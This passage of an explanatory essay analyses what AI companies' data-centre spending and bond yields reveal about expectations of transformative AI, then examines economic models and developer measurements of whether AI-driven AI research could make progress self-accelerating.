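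A crash in 2027 would therefore affect late forecast dates much more than early ones. It would probably come too late to prevent a superhuman AI researcher that was already a few months away. But if such a system still needed a hundredfold increase in training compute, the crash could postpone it by many years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute is growing 5x a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. If the increase came only from better chips at the same cost, it would take 11 to 12 years.

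## What the spending reveals about the spenders' expectations

If they keep to their plans, the five largest American spenders will invest about $2.5 trillion between 2024 and 2027. Equipment that nobody needs loses money, so many observers conclude that firms risking so much must expect transformative AI. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, because it infers beliefs from choices rather than statements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, calls the investment an implicit forecast by firms with "skin in the game". The five firms now spend more every day than the roughly $500 million that the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a database of knowledge called Cyc, received over a decade.

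The argument requires both that the spending shows the firms expect AI to earn a great deal of money and that AI earning that much would be transformative. The case for the first is much stronger than the case for the second.

### From investment to expected productivity

Wachter and Wachter turn the first step into a calculation. A firm gains by adding equipment as long as the last dollar's worth earns at least its yearly cost. They put that cost at 40 cents, of which 25 cents covers the value that chips and servers lose each year and 15 cents covers the return that investors demand. Each additional machine tends to earn less than the one before, so the firm eventually stops adding more. If it then starts buying on a huge scale, something must have raised what each machine can earn. In the model, when productivity rises by some factor, the amount of equipment the firm wants to own rises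 by the same factor.

The five firms spent $155 billion in 2022, and Wachter and Wachter assume that this only replaced what had worn out. If a quarter wears out each year, the firms owned $620 billion worth of capital. Suppose productivity then rises by a factor f. Total investment over the four years from 2024 to 2027 is:

I = K × (δ + (f − 1) + 3δf)

K is the initial $620 billion and δ is the yearly depreciation rate, 0.25. The first term replaces what wears out in 2024, the second pays for the expansion, and the third replaces what wears out of the enlarged stock over the next three years. Solving for f gives:

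f = (I/K + 1 − δ) / (1 + 3δ) = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The firms are behaving as if the productivity of their AI business had risen about 2.7-fold. Only about $1,050 billion of the $2,452 billion adds to the stock of equipment, and the rest replaces equipment as it wears out.

The required return cancels out of the calculation as long as it stays the same. If it had dropped from 15% to 10%, firms would want about 22% more equipment without any gain in productivity, and f would fall to 2.2. Wachter and Wachter think required returns have, if anything, risen.

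The timing of the spending matters more. Almost half of the total is estimated spending for 2027, which the firms can still cut. The same method applied to 2024–2026 gives a factor of only about 2.0. But the formula also assumes that the firms did all their expanding in 2024. Most of the purchases come late, so they have less time to wear out. Adding each year's spending to what survives from the year before gives a stock of about $2.16 trillion at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the starting level. In slides accompanying the paper, Wachter and Wachter give a range of 3.4 to 5.0 for late purchases.

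"Productivity" is also a broad term here because the model has no separate term for demand. A rush of new customers for ordinary cloud services would look the same as a breakthrough in AI. The results for individual firms show that the factor is weak evidence of belief in advanced AI.

| Firm | Capex in 2022 | Capex in 2024–2027 | Implied productivity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0 |
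| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6 |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1 |

Oracle has by far the highest factor, mainly because it spent so little in 2022. Meta, whose chief executive promises superintelligence for everyone, has the second-lowest factor.

### Different beliefs that justify the same spending

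The calculation assumes that the productivity gain has already happened and that firms are not yet preparing for another. But data centres take years to build, so a firm may also buy equipment because a gain might come. Wachter and Wachter have a more general formula that allows for this. The amount of equipment a firm wants rises by a factor of:

f × [(1 − p) + p × g^(2/3)]^(3/2)

Here p is the chance of a further gain in the coming year and g is the size of that gain. Each row of the table gives a set of beliefs that would justify the same 2.7-fold increase in equipment.

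| Gain already achieved (f) | Chance of a further gain next year (p) | Size of the further gain (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 0% | – |
| 1.9-fold | 50% | 1.9-fold |
| None | 50% | 4.9-fold |
| None | 10% | 33-fold |

A firm with the beliefs in the last row thinks AI has achieved nothing so far and will probably achieve nothing next year. It invests because it sees a small chance of an enormous gain. A firm can therefore spend heavily while thinking transformative AI is unlikely, as long as it takes the possibility seriously.

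The spending is also weak evidence of what firms expect in the more distant future, because chips lose their value so quickly. If a chip loses 25% of its value each year, one bought in 2026 will have less than 8% of its value left in 2035. A firm that expected transformative AI in 2035, and nothing profitable before then, would do better to buy its chips later.

### From a productivity gain to GDP

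Wachter and Wachter estimate that the AI sector was only about 3% of the economy before the 2.7-fold gain, so the gain would change the economy less than its size might suggest. Their larger scenarios add one or two further gains of the same size.

| Scenario | Further gains | Probability | AI share of output | Addition to GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% |
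| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% |

Only the moderate scenario comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter derive the probabilities by assuming a 50% chance of a further gain in 2029 and again in 2030, which they chose because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. Changing that assumption would not affect the 2.7 figure. The paper therefore gives no evidence that the firms consider the transformative scenario the most likely.

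The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the top of its range, with 58% in the abstract and conclusion but about 40% in the introduction. The 58% figure fits the paper's own shares of output. If AI grows from 3.1% to 38.7% of the economy while everything else stays the same size, GDP rises by a factor of 0.969/0.613, or 1.58. The 40% may be left over from an earlier draft.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, each year after 2030 has a 4% chance of a further gain. They infer this chance from share prices. They assume that shareholders demand a return five percentage points higher than that on safe bonds, and conclude that shareholders must expect dividends to grow about 7% a year. If shareholders demand only three points more, the chance falls to under 3%. The paper's forecast of 7% long-run growth depends heavily on this inference.

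Wachter and Wachter also convert dollars to power incorrectly. They use $12.5 billion per gigawatt, based on Amodei's estimate of $10–15 billion, but that estimate was a cost per year, not a purchase price. At the $40 billion per gigawatt that Goldman Sachs's prices imply, the equipment in the moderate scenario would draw about 44 GW instead of 141 GW.

An addition of 5.4% to GDP is nearly eight times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7%, although his figure covers only productivity and leaves out the output from additional equipment. Spread over seven years, the 5.4% is about 0.8% a year. By the paper's figures, output per person grew about 0.7% a year for 80 years during the first British industrial revolution. The firms' investment therefore implies a boom that starts at a similar pace, but not that it will last long enough to transform the economy.

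### How much the equipment has to earn

Under the same assumptions, the firms' stock of equipment in the model grows 2.7-fold to $1.67 trillion. To cover 25% depreciation and a 15% return on that stock, the firms need about $667 billion a year in gross profit, meaning revenue minus running costs such as power and staff. Using the later timing of actual purchases raises the stock to $2.16 trillion and the required gross profit to about $865 billion a year.

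AI has to bring in $420–620 billion of this. The rest of both totals, about $250 billion a year, is what the $620 billion worth of equipment that the firms owned before the boom already had to earn from advertising, online shopping and older cloud services.

AI developers' sales are the easiest part of current AI revenue to observe. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. Adding cloud companies' sales to these figures would count some dollars twice, because the developers use some of their revenue to pay for compute.

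In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei illustrated how the money divides. In his example, a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half for research and half to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion. Two-thirds of the customers' money therefore goes to the owners of the chips. If that held for OpenAI and Anthropic, about $90 billion of their $135 billion would go to the owners, who would still have to pay for power and staff.

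That is between a fifth and a seventh of what the five firms need from AI. The comparison omits the firms' own AI services, cloud customers other than the two developers, and any improvement in advertising. It also counts money that goes to smaller cloud companies as if it went to the five firms. Developers also pay for some compute with investors' money, which improves a cloud company's accounts but cannot continue indefinitely without customers.

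To cover the whole amount on its own, developers' revenue would have to reach about $630–925 billion a year. Growing to that level from $135 billion would take two to three years if revenue doubled annually, or 13 to 17 months at the 4.1-fold annual growth that the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2025. The firms need revenue to keep growing very rapidly for a while, and AGI is only one way that could happen.

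Customers also have to get more value from AI than they pay for it. If they pay a third of what AI is worth to them, revenue of $925 billion implies benefits of about $2.8 trillion a year, or roughly 3% of world output. If they pay only a tenth, the benefits are about 9% of world output. Revenue on this scale therefore requires AI to have a large effect on the economy, and a larger one if competition keeps AI prices low.

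### Rivalry, circular forecasts and customers' orders

Firms can also spend this much when their expectations are inconsistent with one another. Suppose five firms compete for a market that will support $1 trillion worth of equipment, and each expects to win 40% of it. Each firm's plan to build $400 billion worth looks reasonable, but their expected shares add up to 200%, so together they build twice as much as the market can support. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by Dasgupta and Stiglitz that research races with one winner lead to this kind of overinvestment.

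*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (Kuhle, 2026) gives a more exact account. It models people who invest in their education when their pay depends partly on their own productivity and partly on outdoing others. Each person invests until one more dollar of investment would raise their pay by only a dollar. If half of pay depends on outdoing others, that last dollar adds only 50 cents to total output, because the other 50 cents of pay comes at rivals' expense. Kuhle applies the model to AI firms by analogy, replacing a person's skill with an AI model's.

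Kuhle also argues that AI firms may invest as much as they can borrow, because income rises exponentially with skill. If skill rises with the logarithm of investment, as AI capability roughly does with compute, income is proportional to investment raised to some power c. Firms eventually stop investing if c is less than 1, but keep investing up to their borrowing limit if c is greater than 1. Kuhle does not measure c for AI firms. He notes that Google planned $185 billion of capital spending for 2026 after a cash flow of $165 billion in 2025, which is consistent with his model but also with ordinary confidence in future customers.

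Sarma and colleagues likewise think that a firm may spend without considering transformative AI likely, because it would be catastrophic if a competitor got there first. They add that the largest investors often make the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts are not independent evidence. The forecasts attract money, which people then cite as evidence for the forecasts. The biggest firms also have few other attractive ways to invest such large sums. Language models drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' report and RAND's researchers checked it, so it is more useful as a summary of arguments than as new evidence.

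Signed orders offer a simpler explanation for part of the spending. Wachter and Wachter list commitments to Amazon's AI chips of two gigawatts from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. Microsoft's commitments to leases that had yet to begin rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. Amazon can build for these customers without any opinion about AGI, as long as it expects them to pay. But their ability to pay depends on rapid growth and on investors who believe in it, and lenders have already become reluctant to finance the smaller cloud firms. Spending backed by customers' orders therefore still depends on what the developers and their investors believe.

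Firms can also invest too little. Wachter and Wachter note that cautious managers may prefer a quiet life, and a firm with market power may limit capacity to keep prices high. In either case, the spending would understate what the firms expect. Overbuilding also doesn't prove that a technology has failed. American railway mileage peaked in 1916, and about 63% of the peak network eventually fell out of use, but output per person had nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. Railway companies could use their tracks for decades while they waited for traffic, though, but AI chips don't last that long.

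### Why a believer in near-term AGI may buy less

Amodei expects transformative AI soon but says Anthropic spends somewhat less than some competitors, which makes him a useful test of whether spending reveals expectations. He told Patel in February 2026 that he was 90% confident of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and his hunch was one to two years. If spending tracked such expectations, we would expect him to buy as much compute as he could.

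Amodei explained that Anthropic has to reserve data centres a year or two before it knows what its revenue will be. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to around $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Ordering enough compute to match would commit Anthropic to spending about $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion, a quarter of the first year's compute bill. Amodei said the company would go bankrupt even with $800 billion in revenue.

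The possible reward from buying more compute is much smaller than the possible loss. Amodei sees only "some gain" from buying $1 trillion of compute a year instead of $300 billion, since the returns to research are roughly logarithmic, while a forecast that is wrong by a single year could destroy the company. Even a correct forecast about the technology would not remove the danger, because the timing of the revenue is also uncertain. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* that Amodei thinks trillions in revenue could follow the technology after one year, two years or conceivably five.

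How much a firm spends depends on what it expects from AI and on how large a loss it could survive if it is wrong. Alphabet and Microsoft can cover losses with profits from their older businesses, so they can spend more than Anthropic even if they expect less from AI. Rankings of AI companies by capex therefore partly measure the strength of their other businesses.

Amodei also told Patel that some rivals were "YOLOing", or committing huge sums on impulse, and that he had the impression they had not "written down the spreadsheet". He competes with these firms and gave no evidence. But if he is right, their spending reveals very little about their expectations, because inferring expectations from spending assumes that the firms weighed costs against expected returns.

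With hindsight, he was more cautious than necessary in the short run, and Anthropic could have afforded more compute. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion in January would have brought the company's annualised revenue to about $38 billion by the end of July, but Reuters reported more than $65 billion. His argument concerns what a company can safely commit to before it knows the outcome, so this result doesn't refute it.

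Amodei thinks construction across the industry as a whole does match his forecast. He estimated that the industry would add 10–15 GW in 2026 and triple that figure each year, reaching about 300 GW in 2029. At his figure of $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, the 2029 capacity would cost $3–4.5 trillion annually. Spending on that scale would be much harder to explain by ordinary cloud demand than the spending so far, but nobody has paid for most of that capacity yet.

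### Spending and scientific opinion

In his 2025 essay *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, the investor David Cahn argued that the probability of AGI implied by data-centre capex was rising with investment, while the probability implied by scientists' reasoning was falling because new models had improved less than expected and prominent researchers had become more cautious. In his view, only AGI could justify proposals to build 100 GW or even 250 GW of data centres.

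The claim is plausible for proposals of that size. At $40 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $4–10 trillion and have to earn $1.6–4 trillion a year to cover the same 40% annual cost. But developers build only about a third of the capacity they announce, so proposals are a poor measure of what firms believe.

Cahn never calculated either probability. He also excluded Microsoft and Amazon, which he thought were mainly pursuing wider use of existing AI. Those two firms account for half of the five firms' spending in 2024–2027, so by his reasoning the inference to AGI covers only the other half. His evidence about scientists was a few public remarks, including Sam Altman's phrase "gentle singularity", which is more about how smooth the change will be than when it will come.

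He also warned that the rush to build could delay AGI. AI companies were hiring students away from PhD programmes and concentrating on larger language models and reinforcement learning. If AGI requires a different scientific idea, fewer people would be looking for it.

In December 2025, Cahn predicted in *AI in 2026* that 2026 would be a "Year of Delays" for both data centres and AGI. He was largely right about data centres, where delays seem to have become more common. He correctly named industrial equipment as a bottleneck but did not mention local opposition or grid connections. He suggested that hyperscalers storing uninstalled chips would be a telltale sign of delays. Surveys of construction count late projects rather than stored chips, so they do not show whether this has happened. The delays slowed an enormous expansion, but construction still grew rapidly.

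His prediction about AGI looks wrong. He described a new consensus that AGI would arrive in the 2030s at the earliest, and he expected that view to spread. The date matched at least one common forecast, since Metaculus users put AGI at around 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. But some of the most closely followed forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's, then moved earlier. Even if those forecasts prove mistaken, they contradict his prediction, which was about how opinion would change. If there was a gap between spending and scientific opinion in 2025, it had probably narrowed by November 2026.

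Cahn also predicted that AI adoption would keep rising and that coding tools and ChatGPT would each approach or pass $10 billion in annual revenue. He was right about the direction, but if the reports about OpenAI and Anthropic are accurate, his revenue estimates were much too low.

### What interest rates imply

Interest rates offer evidence of what people who do not build data centres expect. In a simple textbook model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) equals people's basic impatience plus the growth they expect in their incomes plus the yearly chance that they will not survive to spend their savings. If people expect growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, they feel less need to save for a richer future, and the real rate rises by eight percentage points. A 2% yearly chance of human extinction would add about two points.

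Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use long-term real interest rates to test whether investors expect transformative AI. Investors who are hopeful about it and investors who are alarmed by it should both save less, so either belief should raise those rates. But real interest rates on 30- to 50-year horizons were low when they first made the argument. They offered two explanations: transformative AI is unlikely within those decades, or markets are badly underestimating it.

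*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) extends the test to long-term assets in general, including US government bonds with no direct connection to AI. Bond prices have the advantage of not depending on which AI company wins. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that transformative AGI should raise the value of companies that own or complement it and lower the value of companies it could replace. High prices for AI companies alone could mean only that investors expect the industry to be profitable.

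In May 2026, the US government's 30-year inflation-protected bonds paid 2.7%, according to Wachter and Wachter. That is far below what the simple model would predict if most investors confidently expected decades of explosive growth. But uncertainty about AI can hide much of the effect of expected growth on interest rates. In Wachter and Wachter's most extreme case, AI has become the entire economy, there is a 4% chance each year of a further boom, and average growth rises by about 3.7 percentage points. If that growth were certain, the safe interest rate would rise by 3.7 points too, but with uncertain growth and moderate risk aversion it rises by only about half a point. This is because most years bring no boom, and people value safe bonds as protection against those years.

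Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay. Wachter and Wachter estimate that investors would then accept 0.2–0.4 percentage points less interest on US debt, which could cancel most of the remaining rise. Their model is also too imprecise to detect an effect this small. Without AI, it gives a safe rate of 3.6%, which differs from the actual 30-year yield by more than the estimated effect of AI.

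Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". More of the same goods would make an extra dollar less valuable in future, but new goods might not. Someone who expects AI to produce a life-extending medicine has good reason to save for it. The prediction about extinction has a similar weakness, because someone who fears extinction may still save in case humanity survives.

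Other models predict a larger rise in interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that wealthier households will control more of the AI systems that replace human labour. Households then compete to accumulate wealth before those systems arrive, although nobody's share grows if everyone does the same. In the baseline scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. If households behaved this way, low interest rates would be strong evidence that they do not expect transformative AI soon. But the model depends on people already planning for how control of AI labour will be divided, and most savers have probably never thought about it.

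Bond prices are therefore good evidence against a widespread, confident expectation of explosive growth. They are much weaker evidence about what the managers of five technology companies believe, since they do not set the price of government debt. Bond prices are also consistent with many investors seeing a modest chance of transformative AI and still wanting safe assets in case it does not arrive.

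## Whether AI doing AI research would make progress feed on itself

AI developers increasingly use AI systems to build better ones. A better model writes more of the code, runs more of the experiments and suggests more of the ideas behind its successor, which then does the same work better. If this feedback loop is strong enough, progress could accelerate even if firms built no more data centres. But if research needs more chips as well as more researchers, the speed of the loop is limited by how fast firms can add computing power.

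The classic argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that it might not, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than machines' ability to find them.

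They therefore ask whether acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up without growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. This is a separate question from whether AI can do all the research, because fully automated research could still slow down as ideas run out, and acceleration could begin while people still do much of the work. They strictly define an intelligence explosion as capability reaching infinity in finite time. No real system could do that, so most people use the term for very rapid growth.

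### Software, chips and factories

The feedback loop could be fastest in software alone. AI systems would find better training methods, which would produce better AI researchers on the chips a developer already has. The loop would not need new data centres, but the number of chips determines how many AI researchers and experiments a developer can run at once. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that current trends point to AI that designs its own successor, but only "given enough compute". According to The Decoder, compute is the only limit on the pace of progress in the company's scenario of full self-improvement.

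AI could also design chips that do more computation per dollar and per watt. This loop is slower because factories must make the chips and data centres must install them before a new design is of use. It depends more on factory output than on new sites, because owners can put new chips into existing buildings if the power supply is sufficient. Cunningham and colleagues leave chip research to future work.

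In the slowest loop, better AI earns more money, which pays for more factories, power plants and data centres, and these make AI better. Because the loop includes construction, every late grid connection or chip factory slows it. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless consider it self-evident that a version of this loop is already running inside individual firms, which spend their growing revenue on more chips and data.

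### Replacing compute with labour

Whether software alone could sustain an acceleration depends on how well extra research labour can make up for a lack of compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a firm changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers, a firm with an elasticity of 2 uses about 20% more compute per researcher, and one with an elasticity of 0.5 uses about 5% more. Economists call the inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

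The standard formula for research effort with equal weights on the two inputs is:

F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is the compute available for research, L is labour (human or artificial), and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. F, K and L all start at 1. When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to F = 2/(1/K + 1/L), so if compute stays at 1, effort approaches 2 as labour grows without limit. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = √(K × L), so 100 times the labour with the same compute gives 10 times the effort.

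| Elasticity | 10x labour | 100x labour | Unlimited labour | 100x labour and 2x compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x | 3.9x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No limit | 14x |
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | No limit | 33x |

With 100 times the labour, doubling compute nearly doubles research effort if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, but adds only about 8% if it is 2. A developer with plenty of AI researchers would therefore gain a great deal from new data centres at the lower elasticity, but very little at the higher one.

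There are reasonable arguments on both sides about whether more research labour can make up for limited experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, note that more labour can reduce the experimentation needed, because researchers can choose their ideas better and test them on a small scale first. Sceptics reply that the ideas eventually need large tests, which no amount of thought can replace.

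Human work can be a bottleneck in the same way. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If writing and reviewing code once took equal time, making the writing instant would at most double the output of finished code.

### Evidence from four AI developers

Whitfill and Wu put the formula for research effort into an equation for the growth of methods:

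dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of methods and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how existing methods affect the search for new ones, and is below 1 if equal percentage improvements get harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

They then suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers. Better methods let the same chips run more copies of the AI, so AI labour grows in proportion to A. The table gives their conditions for an explosion when the stock of chips is fixed. The last column illustrates them with φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8.

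| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | Time for each further doubling of A |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 41% longer than the last |
| 1, with equal weights | φ + λ/2 > 1 | 7% longer than the last |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 19% shorter than the last |

In the last row, if the first doubling takes a year, A becomes infinite after a little over five years. In the top row, the shortage of compute caps effort. An explosion then requires φ above 1, in which case a fixed team of human researchers would eventually cause one too. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

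An elasticity below 1 could still allow a large one-off acceleration. With equal weights, the ceiling on effort is twice its original level at an elasticity of 0.5 and 16 times at 0.8. An acceleration that large would be enough to create many of the dangers of fast progress.

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024. They count 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, but the years they list add up to 25. They assume that each firm chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute, and measure how the mix changed with prices.

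Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms used far more of it per employee. Treating compute as the input to research gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, which would make an explosion possible without new data centres.

Whitfill and Wu's other specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its best models. Each such experiment needed more compute as the models grew. This gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

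In this version, a firm that doubles both its research compute and the size of its training runs can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. New data centres would relieve the bottleneck only if research compute grew faster than training runs. Developers could also relieve it by learning to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. If tests using a thousandth of the compute were reliable, developers could run a thousand of them in place of one full-size experiment. Whitfill and Wu hold this predictive ability constant, but better AI researchers might improve it.

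The data cannot show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs in the second specification, constant. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. An error in the assumed ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the firms knows whether it did.

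The simpler specification has better data, but its estimate dropped from 2.58 to about zero after controlling for the size of training runs, which should not have happened if the specification were correct. Both versions also rely on staff counts that include people outside research and on wages partly estimated from job advertisements. Firms chose staff and compute at the same time, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The data comes almost entirely from human researchers, so applying it to millions of AI researchers is a large extrapolation.

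Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. This experiment would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula for research effort by asking how much each improvement in AI raises it. Acceleration is self-sustaining in their model if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

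(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better methods) > 1

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, where a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, or 6.5 points per unit of its natural logarithm. With these estimates, progress would feed on itself only if each additional point raised research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

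Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025. If each point raised research effort by 15%, effort would have risen nearly twelvefold. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, which implies a gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger.

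The true figure is probably lower than 9%. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to labour. An earlier study they cite put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training models. If labour also contributes a third of research effort, and the elasticity of substitution is 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort by only 1.6 times, or 3% per point. However, an average over 16 points can hide a stronger effect from the newest models.

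Even an acceleration that meets the condition might be temporary. Suppose a training method has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step needed no compute at all, the method would only become twice as efficient. Similarly, software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast. AI might also get much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, including some AI research, but remain poor at choosing research directions.

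Compute could also be a bottleneck at the training stage. Gundlach and colleagues found that many improvements in methods help more in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods help only until they match the scale of training. AI researchers could then keep finding new methods but would gain nothing from them until someone built a larger computing system.

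The same figures can also be used to test the loop from revenue to compute. Ignoring data and improvements in methods, that loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's index raised a developer's budget for training compute by about 15%. A 16-point gain would therefore have to raise the budget nearly twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in AI companies' revenue of about 3x a year, or less than sixfold between February 2025 and September 2026. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster, reportedly rising more than sixfold between January and July 2026 alone.

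That doesn't mean Anthropic's growth can sustain itself, because better models were only one cause of its revenue, which also depended on sales staff, new products and compute for serving customers. The formula also assumes that a firm can turn extra money into compute at steady prices, which is easier for one fast-growing firm than for a whole industry competing for the same chips and grid connections.

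### Efficiency and capability

Most models of an intelligence explosion treat many poor researchers as equivalent to one good one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work it does per unit of compute. Doing an already automated task better counts as efficiency. A software explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks without supplying more AI labour in total.

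For each, he calculates a rate of return that has to exceed 1:

efficiency return = g_ν / g_R = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

capability return = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R) ≈ 3.45

The growth rates are continuous. Efficiency (g_ν) grows at 0.92, or about 2.5x a year, and research staff (g_R) at 0.86, or about 2.4x. METR's time horizon grows at rate g_h, and s is the share of that growth that comes from software, 46%. The number k describes how research work is spread across short and long tasks. Tadepalli estimates it at 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He sets σ, which here measures substitution between research tasks, at 0.61.

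He then varied all six inputs at random within their plausible ranges, 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. In another 37%, only efficiency progress was too slow. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose and on historical data. Efficiency progress is by far the most important unknown. None of the cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

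In this model, AI labour depends on efficiency multiplied by the number of chips, so building data centres could keep it growing even if efficiency improves slowly. The resulting acceleration would depend on construction, so Tadepalli would not count it as a software explosion. He also leaves out experimental compute. If Whitfill and Wu's second specification is right, a shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion even when both of his conditions hold.

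### What AI developers measure

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the figure was 26% in August 2026. According to Anthropic's own post, it was under 1% in February. The company divided its work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. It has not published the ratings for individual categories, so outsiders cannot check them.

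The index suggests that Tadepalli's estimate of the capability return may be too high. The share of work that Claude did not lead fell from over 99% to 74% in six months. If that decline replaces his estimate from time horizons and his other inputs stay the same, the capability return is about 0.8 instead of 3.45. The comparison is partly unfair to his estimate, because a company may take months to hand over tasks that its AI can already do. But it makes the capability condition look much less secure.

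In a September post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI is aiming for a more independent AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI also says the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, but that measures how much it uses AI rather than how much it gains from it.

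Neither the index nor the intern claim measures how much faster progress has become. Anthropic said in an August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the overall figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version, so the public wording understated how close the figure was to 2.

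METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is newer, and is the only one of these measurements by an outside organisation. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 because METR included unreleased models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

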